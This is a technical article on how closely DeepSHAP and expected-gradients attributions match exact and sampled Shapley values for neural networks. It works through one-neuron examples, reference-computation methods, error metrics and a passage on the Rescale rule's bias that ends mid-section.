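# How closely DeepSHAP and gradient estimators match exact and sampled Shapley values

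## What are DeepSHAP and expected gradients meant to approximate?

Feature attribution is the task of dividing one output of a model among the model's inputs. If a network predicts a patient's risk of death from age, weight and blood pressure, an attribution gives each input a positive or negative number for its contribution to that patient's predicted risk. DeepSHAP and expected gradients are two fast attribution methods for neural networks. People use both to approximate the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that takes too much computation to apply exactly on most networks. The rule does not specify what to put in place of an absent feature, and that choice changes the answer even when the calculation is exact.

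### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for games in which players earn a joint payoff. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's share is the profit they add, averaged over the groups of colleagues who might already be there.

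For a model, the players are the $n$ input features. A coalition $S$ is a subset of the features that keep their actual values while other values replace the rest. The value function $v(S)$ gives the network's output for that coalition. With $N$ for the set of all features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

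The bracket is the marginal contribution of $i$, the change in output when $i$ is added to $S$. The features can be switched from absent to present in $n!$ orders. As Mei and Lin (2026) explain in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, the fraction in front of the bracket is the share of these orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. So the formula averages the marginal contribution of $i$ over all orders.

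The Shapley rule is appealing partly because it is complete, meaning that its attributions sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, the whole change in output. Many other rules are also complete, and the stronger argument for Shapley values is that they are unique. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought this argument to machine learning, along with the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Among attributions that are complete and give nothing to missing features, only Shapley values also satisfy a condition that Lundberg and Lee call consistency: if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, the feature's attribution does not fall.

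A network with one neuron and two features is small enough to work through by hand:

$$f(a,b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a + b - 1)$$

ReLU, the most common nonlinearity in neural networks, returns its argument if the argument is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the input is (1, 1) and an absent feature has the value 0.

| Features present | Input to the network | 2a + b − 1 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
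| none | (0, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| a | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| b | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| a and b | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

If a enters first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and b then raises it from 1 to 2. If b enters first, the output stays at 0 because the neuron sits exactly at its threshold, and a then raises it to 2. Averaged over the two orders, a's attribution is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 and b's is (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. These sum to 2, the total change in output.

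Two features took four evaluations of the network. In general there are $2^n$ coalitions, and the exact value depends on the output for each of them. Storing the outputs helps, since every marginal contribution is then just a subtraction, but nobody can skip the $2^n$ evaluations without some special knowledge of the function. Twenty features need about a million of them. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, put the practical limit at 20 to 25 features. A 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit has 784, hence roughly 10^236 coalitions. (One can evaluate a random sample of coalitions instead, which costs thousands of evaluations and leaves some noise.)

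### What replaces an absent feature

The zeros in the example were a choice. Most networks cannot run with an input missing, so the value function has to supply something, and the simplest option is to take every absent feature from one fixed input, the baseline $x'$. The value function is then

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S})$$

where $x_S$ holds the actual values of the features in $S$ and $x'_{\bar S}$ the baseline values of the others. This function involves no estimation at all, which is convenient, but the baseline can be quite arbitrary. Chen and colleagues give the example of a linear model with gender among its inputs. With an all-zeros baseline, being male gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0, and −10 if the data code men as 1. The predictions are identical in both cases.

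Images have a similar problem. If the baseline is a black image, replacing a black pixel changes nothing, so black pixels get no credit however much the network relies on them. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) demonstrated this with pictures of a black plane, a black horse and an ostrich, using a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The dark pixels received little attribution with a black baseline but a lot when the baseline was 1,000 random training images. The same thing happened with a sampling estimator of the Shapley value, so the fast methods did not cause the problem.

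Hence the usual practice is to use a background set $D$ of $m$ inputs and average the output over them:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{x' \in D} f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S})$$

The Shapley values of this game are called marginal Shapley values. Because the Shapley formula is linear in $v$, a marginal value is the average of the $m$ single-baseline values. DeepSHAP and expected gradients both rely on this to treat one baseline at a time and average at the end.

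Averaging the attributions over several baselines is different from computing them against the average baseline, though. Suppose the background set in the one-neuron example consists of (0, 0) and (1, 0). Against (1, 0), feature a matches the baseline and gets 0, while b gets 1. Averaging these with the earlier 1.5 and 0.5 for (0, 0) gives 0.75 for each feature. The mean of the two baselines is (0.5, 0), and the Shapley values against that single point are 1 and 1. The totals also differ (1.5 and 2), because the output at the mean baseline is different from the average of the outputs at the two baselines.

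The background set also determines what comparison the attribution explains. In the same 2021 paper, Chen and colleagues explained a network's mortality prediction for a 74-year-old man. When he was compared with the general population, his age and sex mattered a great deal. When he was compared with other older men, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less and his physical activity mattered much more. Both sets of values can be exactly right, so an estimator can be meaningfully tested only if the estimate and the exact value use the same background set.

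Conditional Shapley values sample the absent features from their distribution given the present ones. If the coalition contains a person's weight, the replacement values for body mass index must be plausible for that weight. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values this way, then assumed that features are independent to make the computation manageable. Under that assumption, the conditional average becomes a marginal one.

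The two definitions can disagree widely when features are correlated. Suppose a linear model gives one feature a coefficient of zero, but that feature correlates strongly with another that the model uses. The unused feature's marginal value is zero, while its conditional value can be as high as that of the used feature. Both values are correct under their own definitions, since the conditional value reflects the information a feature carries and the marginal value reflects the model's functional form. DeepSHAP and expected gradients take their baselines without regard to which features are present, so marginal values are the appropriate standard for them. A gap between DeepSHAP and conditional values therefore can't be used to measure approximation error, because some or all of it may come from the difference in definitions.

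### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. DeepLIFT works layer by layer to explain the difference between a network's output at the input and its output at a baseline. For one baseline, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the network forward on the input and on the baseline, and record how far each neuron's activation differs between the two runs.
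2. Compute a multiplier for each operation. For a linear or convolutional layer the multiplier is the weight. For a nonlinearity $y = g(z)$ the Rescale rule sets it to $\Delta y / \Delta z$, the change in the nonlinearity's output divided by the change in its input.
3. Go backward from the output to the features, multiplying the multipliers along each path and summing over paths.
4. Multiply the result for each feature by $x_i - x'_i$.

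DeepSHAP repeats this for every baseline in the background set and averages the attributions.

Anyone who knows how networks train will recognise step 3 as backpropagation. *Towards better understanding* makes the link precise: *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) contains a proof that DeepLIFT with this rule equals ordinary backpropagation after one swaps the derivative of each activation function for the ratio $\Delta y / \Delta z$. The swap matters when a neuron has saturated. Its derivative at the input may be zero even though its activation has moved a long way from the baseline, and the ratio still registers the movement. (When $\Delta z$ is close to zero, Shrikumar and colleagues go back to the derivative, to avoid dividing by a tiny number.)

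In the one-neuron example, $2a + b - 1$ goes from −1 at the baseline (0, 0) to 2 at the input, and the output goes from 0 to 2, so the Rescale multiplier is 2/3. Feature a gets 2 × 2/3 = 1.33 and feature b gets 1 × 2/3 = 0.67, while the exact values are 1.5 and 0.5. The attributions still sum to 2, so a completeness check would not detect the error.

Shrikumar and colleagues described DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of Shapley values and credited the connection to earlier work by Lundberg and Lee. In their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee turned DeepLIFT into Deep SHAP, which combines Shapley values for small components of the network (a linear layer, an activation function, a max-pooling unit) into approximate values for the whole network. That version used a single baseline, the average input. The 2021 paper instead averaged attributions over a background set of baselines, on the grounds that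 the average input is the right baseline only for linear models. It also extended the Rescale rule to chains that mix networks with tree models.

"DeepSHAP" can refer to two procedures with different targets. With the background set of (0, 0) and (1, 0), the 2017 version gives 1 and 1, which in this case are the exact Shapley values against the mean baseline but are far from the marginal values of 0.75 and 0.75. The 2021 version gives 0.67 and 0.83, an imperfect estimate of the marginal values, which are the correct target.

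Both versions are attractive because they take little compute. Each baseline needs about one forward and one backward pass, so the work grows with the size of the network times the number of baselines, not exponentially with the number of features. The result is deterministic once the user has fixed the background set. The survey by Chen and colleagues therefore lists DeepSHAP as free of variance, but it also lists it as biased, so extra computation on the same background set does not move it towards the exact value.

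### Expected gradients

Expected gradients starts from Integrated Gradients, which moves in a straight line from a baseline to the input, averages the gradient of the output along the way, and multiplies by the difference between input and baseline:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x') = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, dt$$

This again requires somebody to pick a baseline. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, removed that choice by averaging over baselines from a background distribution as well as over points on the line:

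$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; t \sim U(0,1)} \left[ (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial f(x' + t(x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \right]$$

Here $U(0,1)$ means that $t$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Expected gradients was developed partly to penalise bad attributions during training, not only to explain finished models. An expectation suits training well because it can be estimated in batches with little computation.

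To estimate it, one draws a random baseline and a random $t$, computes a single gradient, scales it, and averages over $R$ such draws. This takes $R$ gradient evaluations, each covering all features at once. The method is often called GradientSHAP in software. With exact averaging, the attributions sum to $f(x)$ minus the mean output over the background distribution, but with finitely many draws this holds only approximately.

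On the one-neuron example with baseline (0, 0), the straight line is $a = b = t$, and the neuron's input is $3t - 1$. The neuron is off for the first third of the line, where the gradient is (0, 0), and on for the rest, where the gradient is (2, 1). The average gradient is (1.33, 0.67), the same as DeepSHAP's result.

The two methods agree for a single neuron because its input also moves in a straight line, and the average slope of a function over an interval is exactly the Rescale ratio. They generally give different attributions on nonlinear networks.

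A single draw in this example returns either (0, 0) or (2, 1), so the estimate for a has a standard error of about 0.09 after 100 draws. More draws reduce that error, but the estimate converges to 1.33, not 1.5. This limit has its own basis in game theory. Integrated Gradients computes the Aumann–Shapley value, which extends the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players who each contribute a negligible amount. Ancona and colleagues doubt how well that assumption fits a model with a limited number of features, some of which may matter a lot individually. Mei and Lin also caution that GradientSHAP does not generally equal the exact Shapley value. Expected gradients is therefore an estimator of Shapley values only in a looser sense than the SHAP label suggests.

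### Linear models

Both methods are exact when the model is linear. If $f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i x_i$, then switching feature $i$ from its baseline value to its actual value changes the output by $\beta_i(x_i - x'_i)$, whichever other features are present. Every marginal contribution is the same, so their average is too. Over a background set the Shapley value becomes

$$\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$$

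where $\mu_i$ is the mean of feature $i$ in the set. DeepSHAP returns this because all its multipliers are weights, and multiplying the weights through the layers recovers $\beta_i$. Expected gradients returns it because the gradient is $\beta_i$ at every point. Ancona and colleagues prove the single-baseline result for DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline, and the 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues proves that their propagation is exact for any chain of linear models.

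The baselines must match. Even on a linear model, expected gradients can miss $\phi_i$ when it uses few draws, because it returns $\beta_i$ times the difference between $x_i$ and the mean of the baselines drawn.

A ReLU network also acts as a linear model here if no neuron crosses its threshold between the baseline and the input or in any of the coalitions. If the −1 in the example were +1, the neuron would stay on throughout. The exact Shapley values with baseline (0, 0) would then be 2 and 1, and both methods would return them.

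## What is the error measured against, and in which units?

DeepSHAP and expected gradients can differ from the Shapley value as soon as neurons cross their thresholds. Measuring this error requires a reference value, which is an exact or very precise Shapley value for the same network, input and background set. It also requires a metric that combines the errors on all features into one number. A noisy reference makes a good estimator look worse than it is, and two metrics can rank the same two estimators in opposite orders.

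### Enumeration

Enumerating all 2^n coalitions gives the most reliable reference, which is exact apart from rounding. With twelve features and one baseline, this takes 4,096 evaluations, which is very little work for a small network. A background set of 100 inputs raises the count to 409,600.

Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, ran the enumeration routine of the shap software library with 100 baselines on a GPU with 48 GB of memory. It finished within seconds for 20 features and ran out of memory at 22. That limit is partly due to the implementation, which could evaluate the coalitions in batches and keep only one averaged output for each. But 30 features and 100 baselines would still need about 10^11 evaluations.

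### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling replaces the average over all orders with an average over a random sample of them. One draws an order, starts from the baseline, and switches the features to their actual values one at a time in that order. Each switch gives a marginal contribution for the feature just switched, so one pass costs $n+1$ evaluations and gives one contribution for every feature. The average over $K$ passes is an unbiased estimate of the Shapley value, with standard error

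$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{K}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the feature's marginal contribution across random orders.

In the one-neuron example, feature a contributes 1 or 2 with equal probability, so $\sigma$ is 0.5. With nine sampled orders, the standard error is 0.17, as large as DeepSHAP's error on that feature (1.33 instead of 1.5). A reference built from nine orders could not reliably show that DeepSHAP is wrong for this feature.

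The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of permutations, so high precision takes many of them. If $\sigma$ is 0.2 and the target standard error is 0.005, sampling needs (0.2/0.005)² = 1,600 permutations. With 12 features and one baseline, each permutation takes 13 evaluations, for a total of 20,800. Enumeration would take 4,096 evaluations and have no sampling error. For these values of $\sigma$ and the target, sampling needs fewer evaluations than enumeration only when there are at least 15 features (25,600 against 32,768 at 15). At 20 features, it needs about one-thirtieth as many.

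$\sigma$ differs between features. It is zero for a feature whose contribution does not depend on the others, so for a linear model and one baseline a single permutation gives the exact answer. It is large for features that interact strongly. Readers therefore can't judge how precise a reference is from the number of permutations alone. They need the standard error, which can be estimated from the spread of the sampled contributions without extra model evaluations.

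With a background set, one option is to draw a new baseline for each permutation. The computation per permutation stays the same, but $\sigma$ now also includes the variation between baselines. Running every permutation against all the baselines instead lowers $\sigma$ but multiplies the computation.

### KernelSHAP with many samples

KernelSHAP gets to the same values through regression. It looks for the additive model that best matches the network's outputs over coalitions, by minimising

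$$\sum_{S \neq \varnothing, N} w(S)\,\Bigl[v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i\Bigr]^2, \qquad w(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

subject to the condition that the $\phi_i$ sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. With these weights, the solution over all coalitions is exactly the vector of Shapley values. In the one-neuron example, the only coalitions in the sum are {a}, with output 1, and {b}, with output 0, and they have equal weight. The problem is then to minimise $(\phi_a - 1)^2 + \phi_b^2$ with $\phi_a + \phi_b = 2$, and the solution is 1.5 and 0.5, as before.

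In practice, KernelSHAP solves the regression on a random sample of coalitions, so every evaluation contributes to the estimate for every feature. If the value function is additive, the estimates are exact once the sample contains enough different coalitions to determine the coefficients.

Sources disagree on whether KernelSHAP is biased. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) object that regression methods give biased estimates and that attempts to fix this have generally increased the variance a lot. The survey by Chen and colleagues lists KernelSHAP as unbiased, but notes that this has been proven for one version, while the original is unbiased only in the limit of many samples, though it also looks unbiased in experiments with moderate numbers. The two accounts agree about large samples, which a reference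 needs anyway. A KernelSHAP reference from a few hundred coalitions is less safe, because repeating the run shows its variance but not its bias.

### Noise in the reference

A sampled reference has an error of its own, and this error ends up in the measured gap. Let $\hat\phi$ be the estimate under test, $\phi$ the exact Shapley value and $R$ the reference. If $R$ is unbiased and independent of $\hat\phi$, then

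$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat\phi - R)^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat\phi - \phi)^2\bigr] + \mathrm{Var}(R)$$

This follows from writing $\hat\phi - R$ as $(\hat\phi - \phi) - (R - \phi)$ and expanding the square. The cross term has zero expectation because the two errors are independent and the reference's error averages to zero.

The raw gap overstates the estimator's error, so the study should subtract the reference's variance from the squared gap. Suppose the reference has a standard error of 0.005. If the estimator's true error is 0.01, the root mean squared gap is expected to be about 0.0112, which is a tolerable overstatement. If the true error is 0.002, the gap is about 0.0054, nearly three times the true error. The subtraction can give a negative number for a single feature, so it only makes sense for an average over many features or inputs.

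DeepSHAP has no sampling noise, so the independence condition holds automatically and the subtraction leaves its squared bias. For expected gradients, subtracting the variance of its own draws as well gives the error that more draws would not remove.

A sampling estimate is not independent of its reference when the reference is a longer run that includes the same samples. If the estimate averages the first $k$ of the reference's $K$ permutations, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single-permutation estimate, the expected squared gap between them is $\sigma^2(1/k - 1/K)$, while the true expected squared error is $\sigma^2/k$. With 500 permutations out of 1,000, the expected squared gap is only half the true value, and subtracting the reference's variance would make the underestimate worse.

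### Regression-adjusted estimators

When enumeration is out of reach, a less noisy sampling method gives a better reference for the same number of evaluations. Witter and colleagues get one by letting a simpler function do most of the work. They run the network on a sample of coalitions and fit a cheap model $f$ to the outputs, either a linear model or an ensemble of decision trees. The Shapley values of $f$ are quick to compute exactly. Because Shapley values are linear in the value function,

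$$\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(f) + \phi_i(v - f)$$

and sampling only has to estimate the second term. The noise then depends on how badly $f$ fits $v$, and a good fit leaves little of it.

The result is unbiased only if the correction uses coalitions that played no part in fitting $f$. Otherwise $f$ already fits them, the differences $v - f$ are too small, and the estimate stays too close to $\phi_i(f)$. Cross-fitting avoids this by splitting the sample into parts (ten in the experiments), fitting $f$ on all but one, estimating the correction on the part left out, then repeating this for each part and averaging the results. With trees this takes 2.6 to 9.9 times as long as the simple version, but subtracting the reference's variance as described above requires it.

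The experiments cover eight datasets with 40 evaluations per feature. The metric is the squared length of the error vector divided by the squared length of the vector of exact values. The tree version averaged 0.000135, against 0.000876 for KernelSHAP and 0.00148 for permutation sampling. The paper's abstract reports the improvement over permutation sampling as a factor of 11. Because the metric uses squared errors, the improvement in the units of the attributions is a factor of about 3.3 (roughly 1.2% against 3.8%). This is still a large gain, since permutation sampling would need about 11 times as many evaluations to match the tree version's accuracy.

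The advantage may not carry over fully to neural networks. Witter and colleagues enumerated the exact values for neural networks only on datasets with fewer than 30 features. On the larger datasets they explained a random forest, which a tree-based $f$ is well suited to imitating. When Boetius and colleagues independently tested the tree version on neural networks, its performance varied widely between datasets.

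### Verified SHAP

Verified SHAP computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on each Shapley value and tightens them until they meet. It uses methods from neural network verification, which aims to prove statements about a network's output for a whole region of inputs. The main method in that field is bound propagation, which starts with a range for each input and computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain the output.

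The algorithm groups coalitions by fixing some features as present and some as absent and leaving the rest open. For each group, bound propagation gives a lowest and a highest possible marginal contribution. If a group fixes $s$ features, of which $r$ are present, the coalitions in it have a total weight in the Shapley formula of

$$\frac{1}{(s+1)\binom{s}{r}}$$

The algorithm multiplies each group's bounds by the group's weight and sums the results to get bounds on the Shapley value. It then splits the groups that contribute most to the remaining gap, each on one more feature, and repeats. It saves computation because a group whose bounds already coincide needs no more splitting, however many coalitions it holds.

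The one-neuron example needs a single split. For feature a, the initial group lets b take any value between 0 and 1. The output is between 1 and 2 with a present and 0 with a absent, so a's Shapley value lies between 1 and 2, a range that includes DeepSHAP's 1.33. Splitting on b gives two groups of weight 1/2, with contributions of exactly 1 and 2, so both bounds become 1.5, which rules out DeepSHAP's answer.

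Boetius and colleagues timed the method on tabular networks with one to three hidden layers of at most 64 neurons each, using 100 baselines and a ten-minute limit. The times below are medians over ten inputs. "Within 10%" means that half the distance between the bounds is at most 10% of the network's output.

| Dataset | Features | Enumeration | Verified SHAP, within 10% | Verified SHAP, exact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
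| Obesity | 16 | 4 s | 18 s | 18 s |
| German credit | 20 | 9 s | 16 s | 20 s |
| Mushroom | 22 | out of memory | 17 s | 25 s |
| Credit default | 23 | out of memory | 127 s | 133 s |
| Automobile | 25 | out of memory | 81 s | 316 s |
| Steel plates | 27 | out of memory | 37 s | not reached |
| Breast cancer | 30 | out of memory | 49 s | not reached |
| Annealing | 38 | out of memory | 269 s | not reached |
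| Sonar | 60 | out of memory | 13 s | not reached |

Exact values are therefore available for up to 25 features, or 2^25 (about 33 million) coalitions. Above that, only bounds are available, and a bound of 10% of the output is too loose to measure the error of a decent estimator. Below 22 features, plain enumeration is faster.

The running time depends on how quickly the splitting reaches groups on which the network is nearly linear, not on the number of features. Sonar has 60 features and took 13 seconds to reach 10%, while the credit-default network has 23 and took over two minutes. On HepatitisC (28 features), LungCancer (56) and Online News (58), the splitting did not reach such groups within the time limit. Network size does not explain this, since the LungCancer network has only two hidden layers of four neurons. The width of the initial bounds predicts the difficulty well, so a user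 can decide early whether to give up.

Boetius and colleagues explained a convolutional network's score for "4" on a picture of a 2. The network classifies images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They divided the picture into an 8-by-8 grid of patches, or superpixels, and treated each as one feature with a baseline of zero. That makes 2^64 coalitions, but the algorithm found the exact Shapley values in 34 seconds because the output stays constant across very many of them. The zero baseline probably helped a lot, since most of an MNIST image is black and the black patches match the baseline. One picture with that baseline is little evidence that 64 features are manageable in general.

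Boetius and colleagues tested four sampling methods against exact Shapley values: KernelSHAP, a refinement of it called Leverage SHAP, and the linear and tree versions of the regression-adjusted estimator. They did not test DeepSHAP or expected gradients, although the paper names DeepSHAP among the estimators that lack a proper standard of comparison.

If only bounds on the exact value are available, the error of an estimate is uncertain. An estimate between the bounds could be exactly right or wrong by as much as the distance to the farther bound. For the steel-plates network, Boetius and colleagues report an "optimistic" squared error based on the distance to the nearer bound. This is the smallest possible squared error when the estimate lies outside the bounds, but for an estimate inside them the smallest possible error is zero.

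### Metrics

Write $e_i = \hat\phi_i - \phi_i$ for the error on feature $i$. Suppose a network has five features, and two estimators, P and Q, give these attributions:

| Feature | Exact | P | Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| D | −0.04 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

P swaps the two most important features, while Q orders those two correctly but puts the minor ones in the wrong order. The scores below use rankings by absolute value.

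| Metric | Definition | P | Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RMSE | root of the mean squared error over features | 0.076 | 0.044 |
| Relative error | RMSE divided by the total change in output (0.84) | 9.0% | 5.3% |
| Largest error | largest absolute error on any feature | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Spearman correlation | correlation between the two rankings | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| NDCG | ranking score that weights the top places most | 0.90 | 0.996 |
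| Top-1 overlap | share of the true top feature recovered | 0 | 1 |
| Top-3 overlap | share of the true top three recovered | 1 | 0.67 |
| Sign agreement | share of features with the correct sign | 1 | 0.6 |

Q is better on five of these and P on the other three. Q is the better choice for finding which feature matters most, and P for finding whether each feature raises or lowers the prediction.

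RMSE, or root mean squared error, is

$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i^2}$$

Many papers report the MSE, which is the square of the RMSE. RMSE is in the units of the network's output, so it isn't comparable between networks with different outputs. Even for a single classifier, attributions of the log-odds and of the probability are on different scales. A change of 0.1 in log-odds moves the probability by about 0.025 near 50% and by about 0.001 near 99%. RMSE also falls when there are many unimportant features, as there can be among the pixels of an image. If two features have errors of 0.1 and the rest are correct, the RMSE is 0.045 with 10 features and 0.0045 with 1,000.

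Dividing the error by another quantity removes the units, but the result depends on the divisor. In the one-neuron example, DeepSHAP's errors are −0.17 and +0.17. Each is 8% of the change in output in size, but the ratio that Witter and colleagues use gives 15% after taking the square root. Dividing by the change in output can also mislead when positive and negative attributions cancel. If the exact values are 5 and −4.9, the output changes by only 0.1, so a trivial error of 0.1 counts as 100%. The raw output, which Boetius and colleagues use for their bounds, has a different weakness, since part of it was already present at the baseline.

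The largest error shows when a single feature's attribution is badly wrong, which RMSE would obscure by averaging over features. It doesn't indicate how many other features have wrong attributions, or whether that feature was important.

Spearman correlation ignores the sizes of the attributions and looks only at their order. Without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the feature's two ranks. An estimator that returned every value ten times too large would score a perfect 1. A swap between ranks 1 and 2 costs exactly as much as a swap between the last two ranks, which is why Q does badly here. On an input where most features have attributions close to zero, the score depends largely on how the estimator happens to order them. Papers also need to say whether they rank signed or absolute values. A feature with a large negative attribution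 comes last in one ranking and may come first in the other.

NDCG, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain, comes from the evaluation of search engines. In its usual form, it divides the true importance of the feature at each place $j$ in the estimator's ranking by $\log_2(j+1)$, adds up the results, and divides the total by the same total for the correct ranking. Mistakes near the top therefore lower the score more. However, bad rankings still get high scores. With true importances of 3, 2 and 1, a completely reversed ranking scores 0.79. P has an NDCG of 0.9 even though it names the wrong top feature.

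Top-k overlap is close to what many users need, since people tend to read only the first few features in a chart. It doesn't measure the order within the top $k$ or the sizes of the attributions, and a near-tie at the boundary can lower it. Chance agreement is considerable. With 12 features, two random top-five lists share 42% of their members on average. Sign agreement is also sensitive to small differences, but among the lowest-ranked features, because a flipped sign on an attribution of 0.001 counts as much as one on 0.5.

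Each of these measures describes one input, so a study has to average over many, and a few bad runs can dominate the mean. This happened in the experiments of Witter and colleagues on the Adult census dataset, where permutation sampling had a mean relative squared error of 0.0043, but the error was below 0.0026 in three quarters of the runs.

### Sum checks

Both P and Q sum to 0.84, as the exact values do. For any complete estimator the two sums are equal, so the errors cancel:

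$$\sum_i e_i = \sum_i \hat\phi_i - \sum_i \phi_i = 0$$

The estimator's errors sum to zero across features, so with two features they are equal and opposite, as with DeepSHAP's −0.17 and +0.17. The average signed error is therefore always zero, which makes it useless as a metric.

A sum check gives one equation for $n$ unknown attributions, so it leaves $n-1$ of them free. A method that gave every feature an equal share of the change in output would pass. A failed check can reveal that the software mishandled one of the network's operations, or that expected gradients used too few draws.

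### A case where the metrics disagree

The metrics also conflict on a real network. In *Scalable, Axiomatic Explanations of Deep Alzheimer's Diagnosis from Heterogeneous Data*, Pölsterl, Aigner and Wachinger (2021) explain a network that diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from clinical data and the shape of the hippocampus, a part of the brain. The network reads the shape as a cloud of 1,024 points, far too many to enumerate every coalition. Their estimator, SVEHNN, passes probability distributions through the network to approximate the average output over all coalitions of a given size.

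The check against exact values used a smaller PointNet, trained to tell the letter X from the letter I in clouds of 16 points. Absent points were moved to the origin. The figures are averages over 100 clouds.

| Method | Evaluations | MSE | Spearman | NDCG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 65,538 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Permutation sampling | 32,000 | 0.0008 | 0.951 | 0.999 |
| Permutation sampling | 512 | 0.0340 | 0.544 | 0.948 |
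| SVEHNN | 512 | 0.0443 | 0.692 | 0.964 |
| Occlusion | 17 | 16.1 | 0.318 | 0.866 |

Pölsterl and colleagues report that at 512 evaluations, sampling has the lower squared error and their method, SVEHNN, has the better ranking. They attribute SVEHNN's higher squared error to its assumption that activations inside the network follow a normal distribution. Such an error plausibly shifts similar points in the same direction, which would preserve much of their order, whereas sampling noise affects each point separately and reorders those with similar values. Whatever the cause, which method looks better depends on whether the comparison uses squared error or ranking.

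Occlusion removes one point at a time and records the change in output. Its MSE is more than 300 times that of SVEHNN, but its NDCG is still 0.866, so a reader who treats NDCG as a percentage will greatly overestimate its accuracy.

When exact values are unavailable, a result like the sampling run with 32,000 evaluations often serves as the reference. That run has a tiny MSE, but its rank correlation with the exact values is only 0.951, so an estimator that returned the exact Shapley values would also score only 0.951 against it. Unlike the variance in a squared difference, this loss can't be subtracted afterwards, so rank correlations against a sampled reference have a ceiling somewhere below 1. Comparing two independent runs of the reference gives a rough estimate of that ceiling.

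## Why does DeepSHAP depart from the Shapley value?

Part of DeepSHAP's bias arises inside each layer, where the method divides a neuron's change in output among its inputs in the wrong proportions. The rest is composition error. DeepSHAP multiplies the layers' results together, but multiplying the Shapley values of individual layers doesn't generally give the Shapley values of the whole network.

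### Which rule DeepSHAP uses

Papers disagree about which rule DeepSHAP uses inside a layer. Ancona and colleagues describe it as a variant of RevealCancel, DeepLIFT's alternative to the Rescale rule, but leave it out of their experiments because it is equivalent to the Rescale version when the baseline is zero. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019), the workshop forerunner of the paper on series of models, allows either rule. In the 2022 journal version of that paper, Chen and colleagues write that the original description of DeepSHAP was too brief and informal to show exactly how it works. They take it to be the Rescale rule, and they rename their own many-baseline version G-DeepSHAP.

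Here DeepSHAP means the Rescale rule averaged over a background set. Lundberg and Lee gave a separate exact algorithm for max-pooling layers, so if a network has these layers, one also needs to know how the software treats them.

### Error inside one layer

Take a neuron with output $y = g(z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of inputs plus a constant. The Rescale rule gives input $i$ the amount

$$\frac{w_i (x_i - x'_i)}{\Delta z}\,\Delta y$$

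which is a share of the output change in proportion to the input's weighted change. The workshop paper interprets this as two steps. The rule first finds the exact Shapley value of $z$ as a whole, which is simply $\Delta y$, and then passes it back linearly to the inputs.

The exact calculation adds the features' weighted changes one at a time. With a ReLU, only the part of each change above the threshold affects the output. A feature's change may therefore have no effect if it is added early but full effect if it is added late. The proportional split matches the Shapley value only if every feature loses the same fraction of its change, averaged over all orders.

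How far DeepSHAP departs from the Shapley value depends on the neuron's threshold $t$. The table shows this for the neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a + b - t)$ at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). The row for $t = 1$ is the earlier one-neuron example.

| t | Output with a only | Output with b only | Output with both | Exact values (a, b) | Rescale rule (a, b) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
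| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.33, 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1, 0.5 | 1, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.67, 0.33 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.33, 0.17 |

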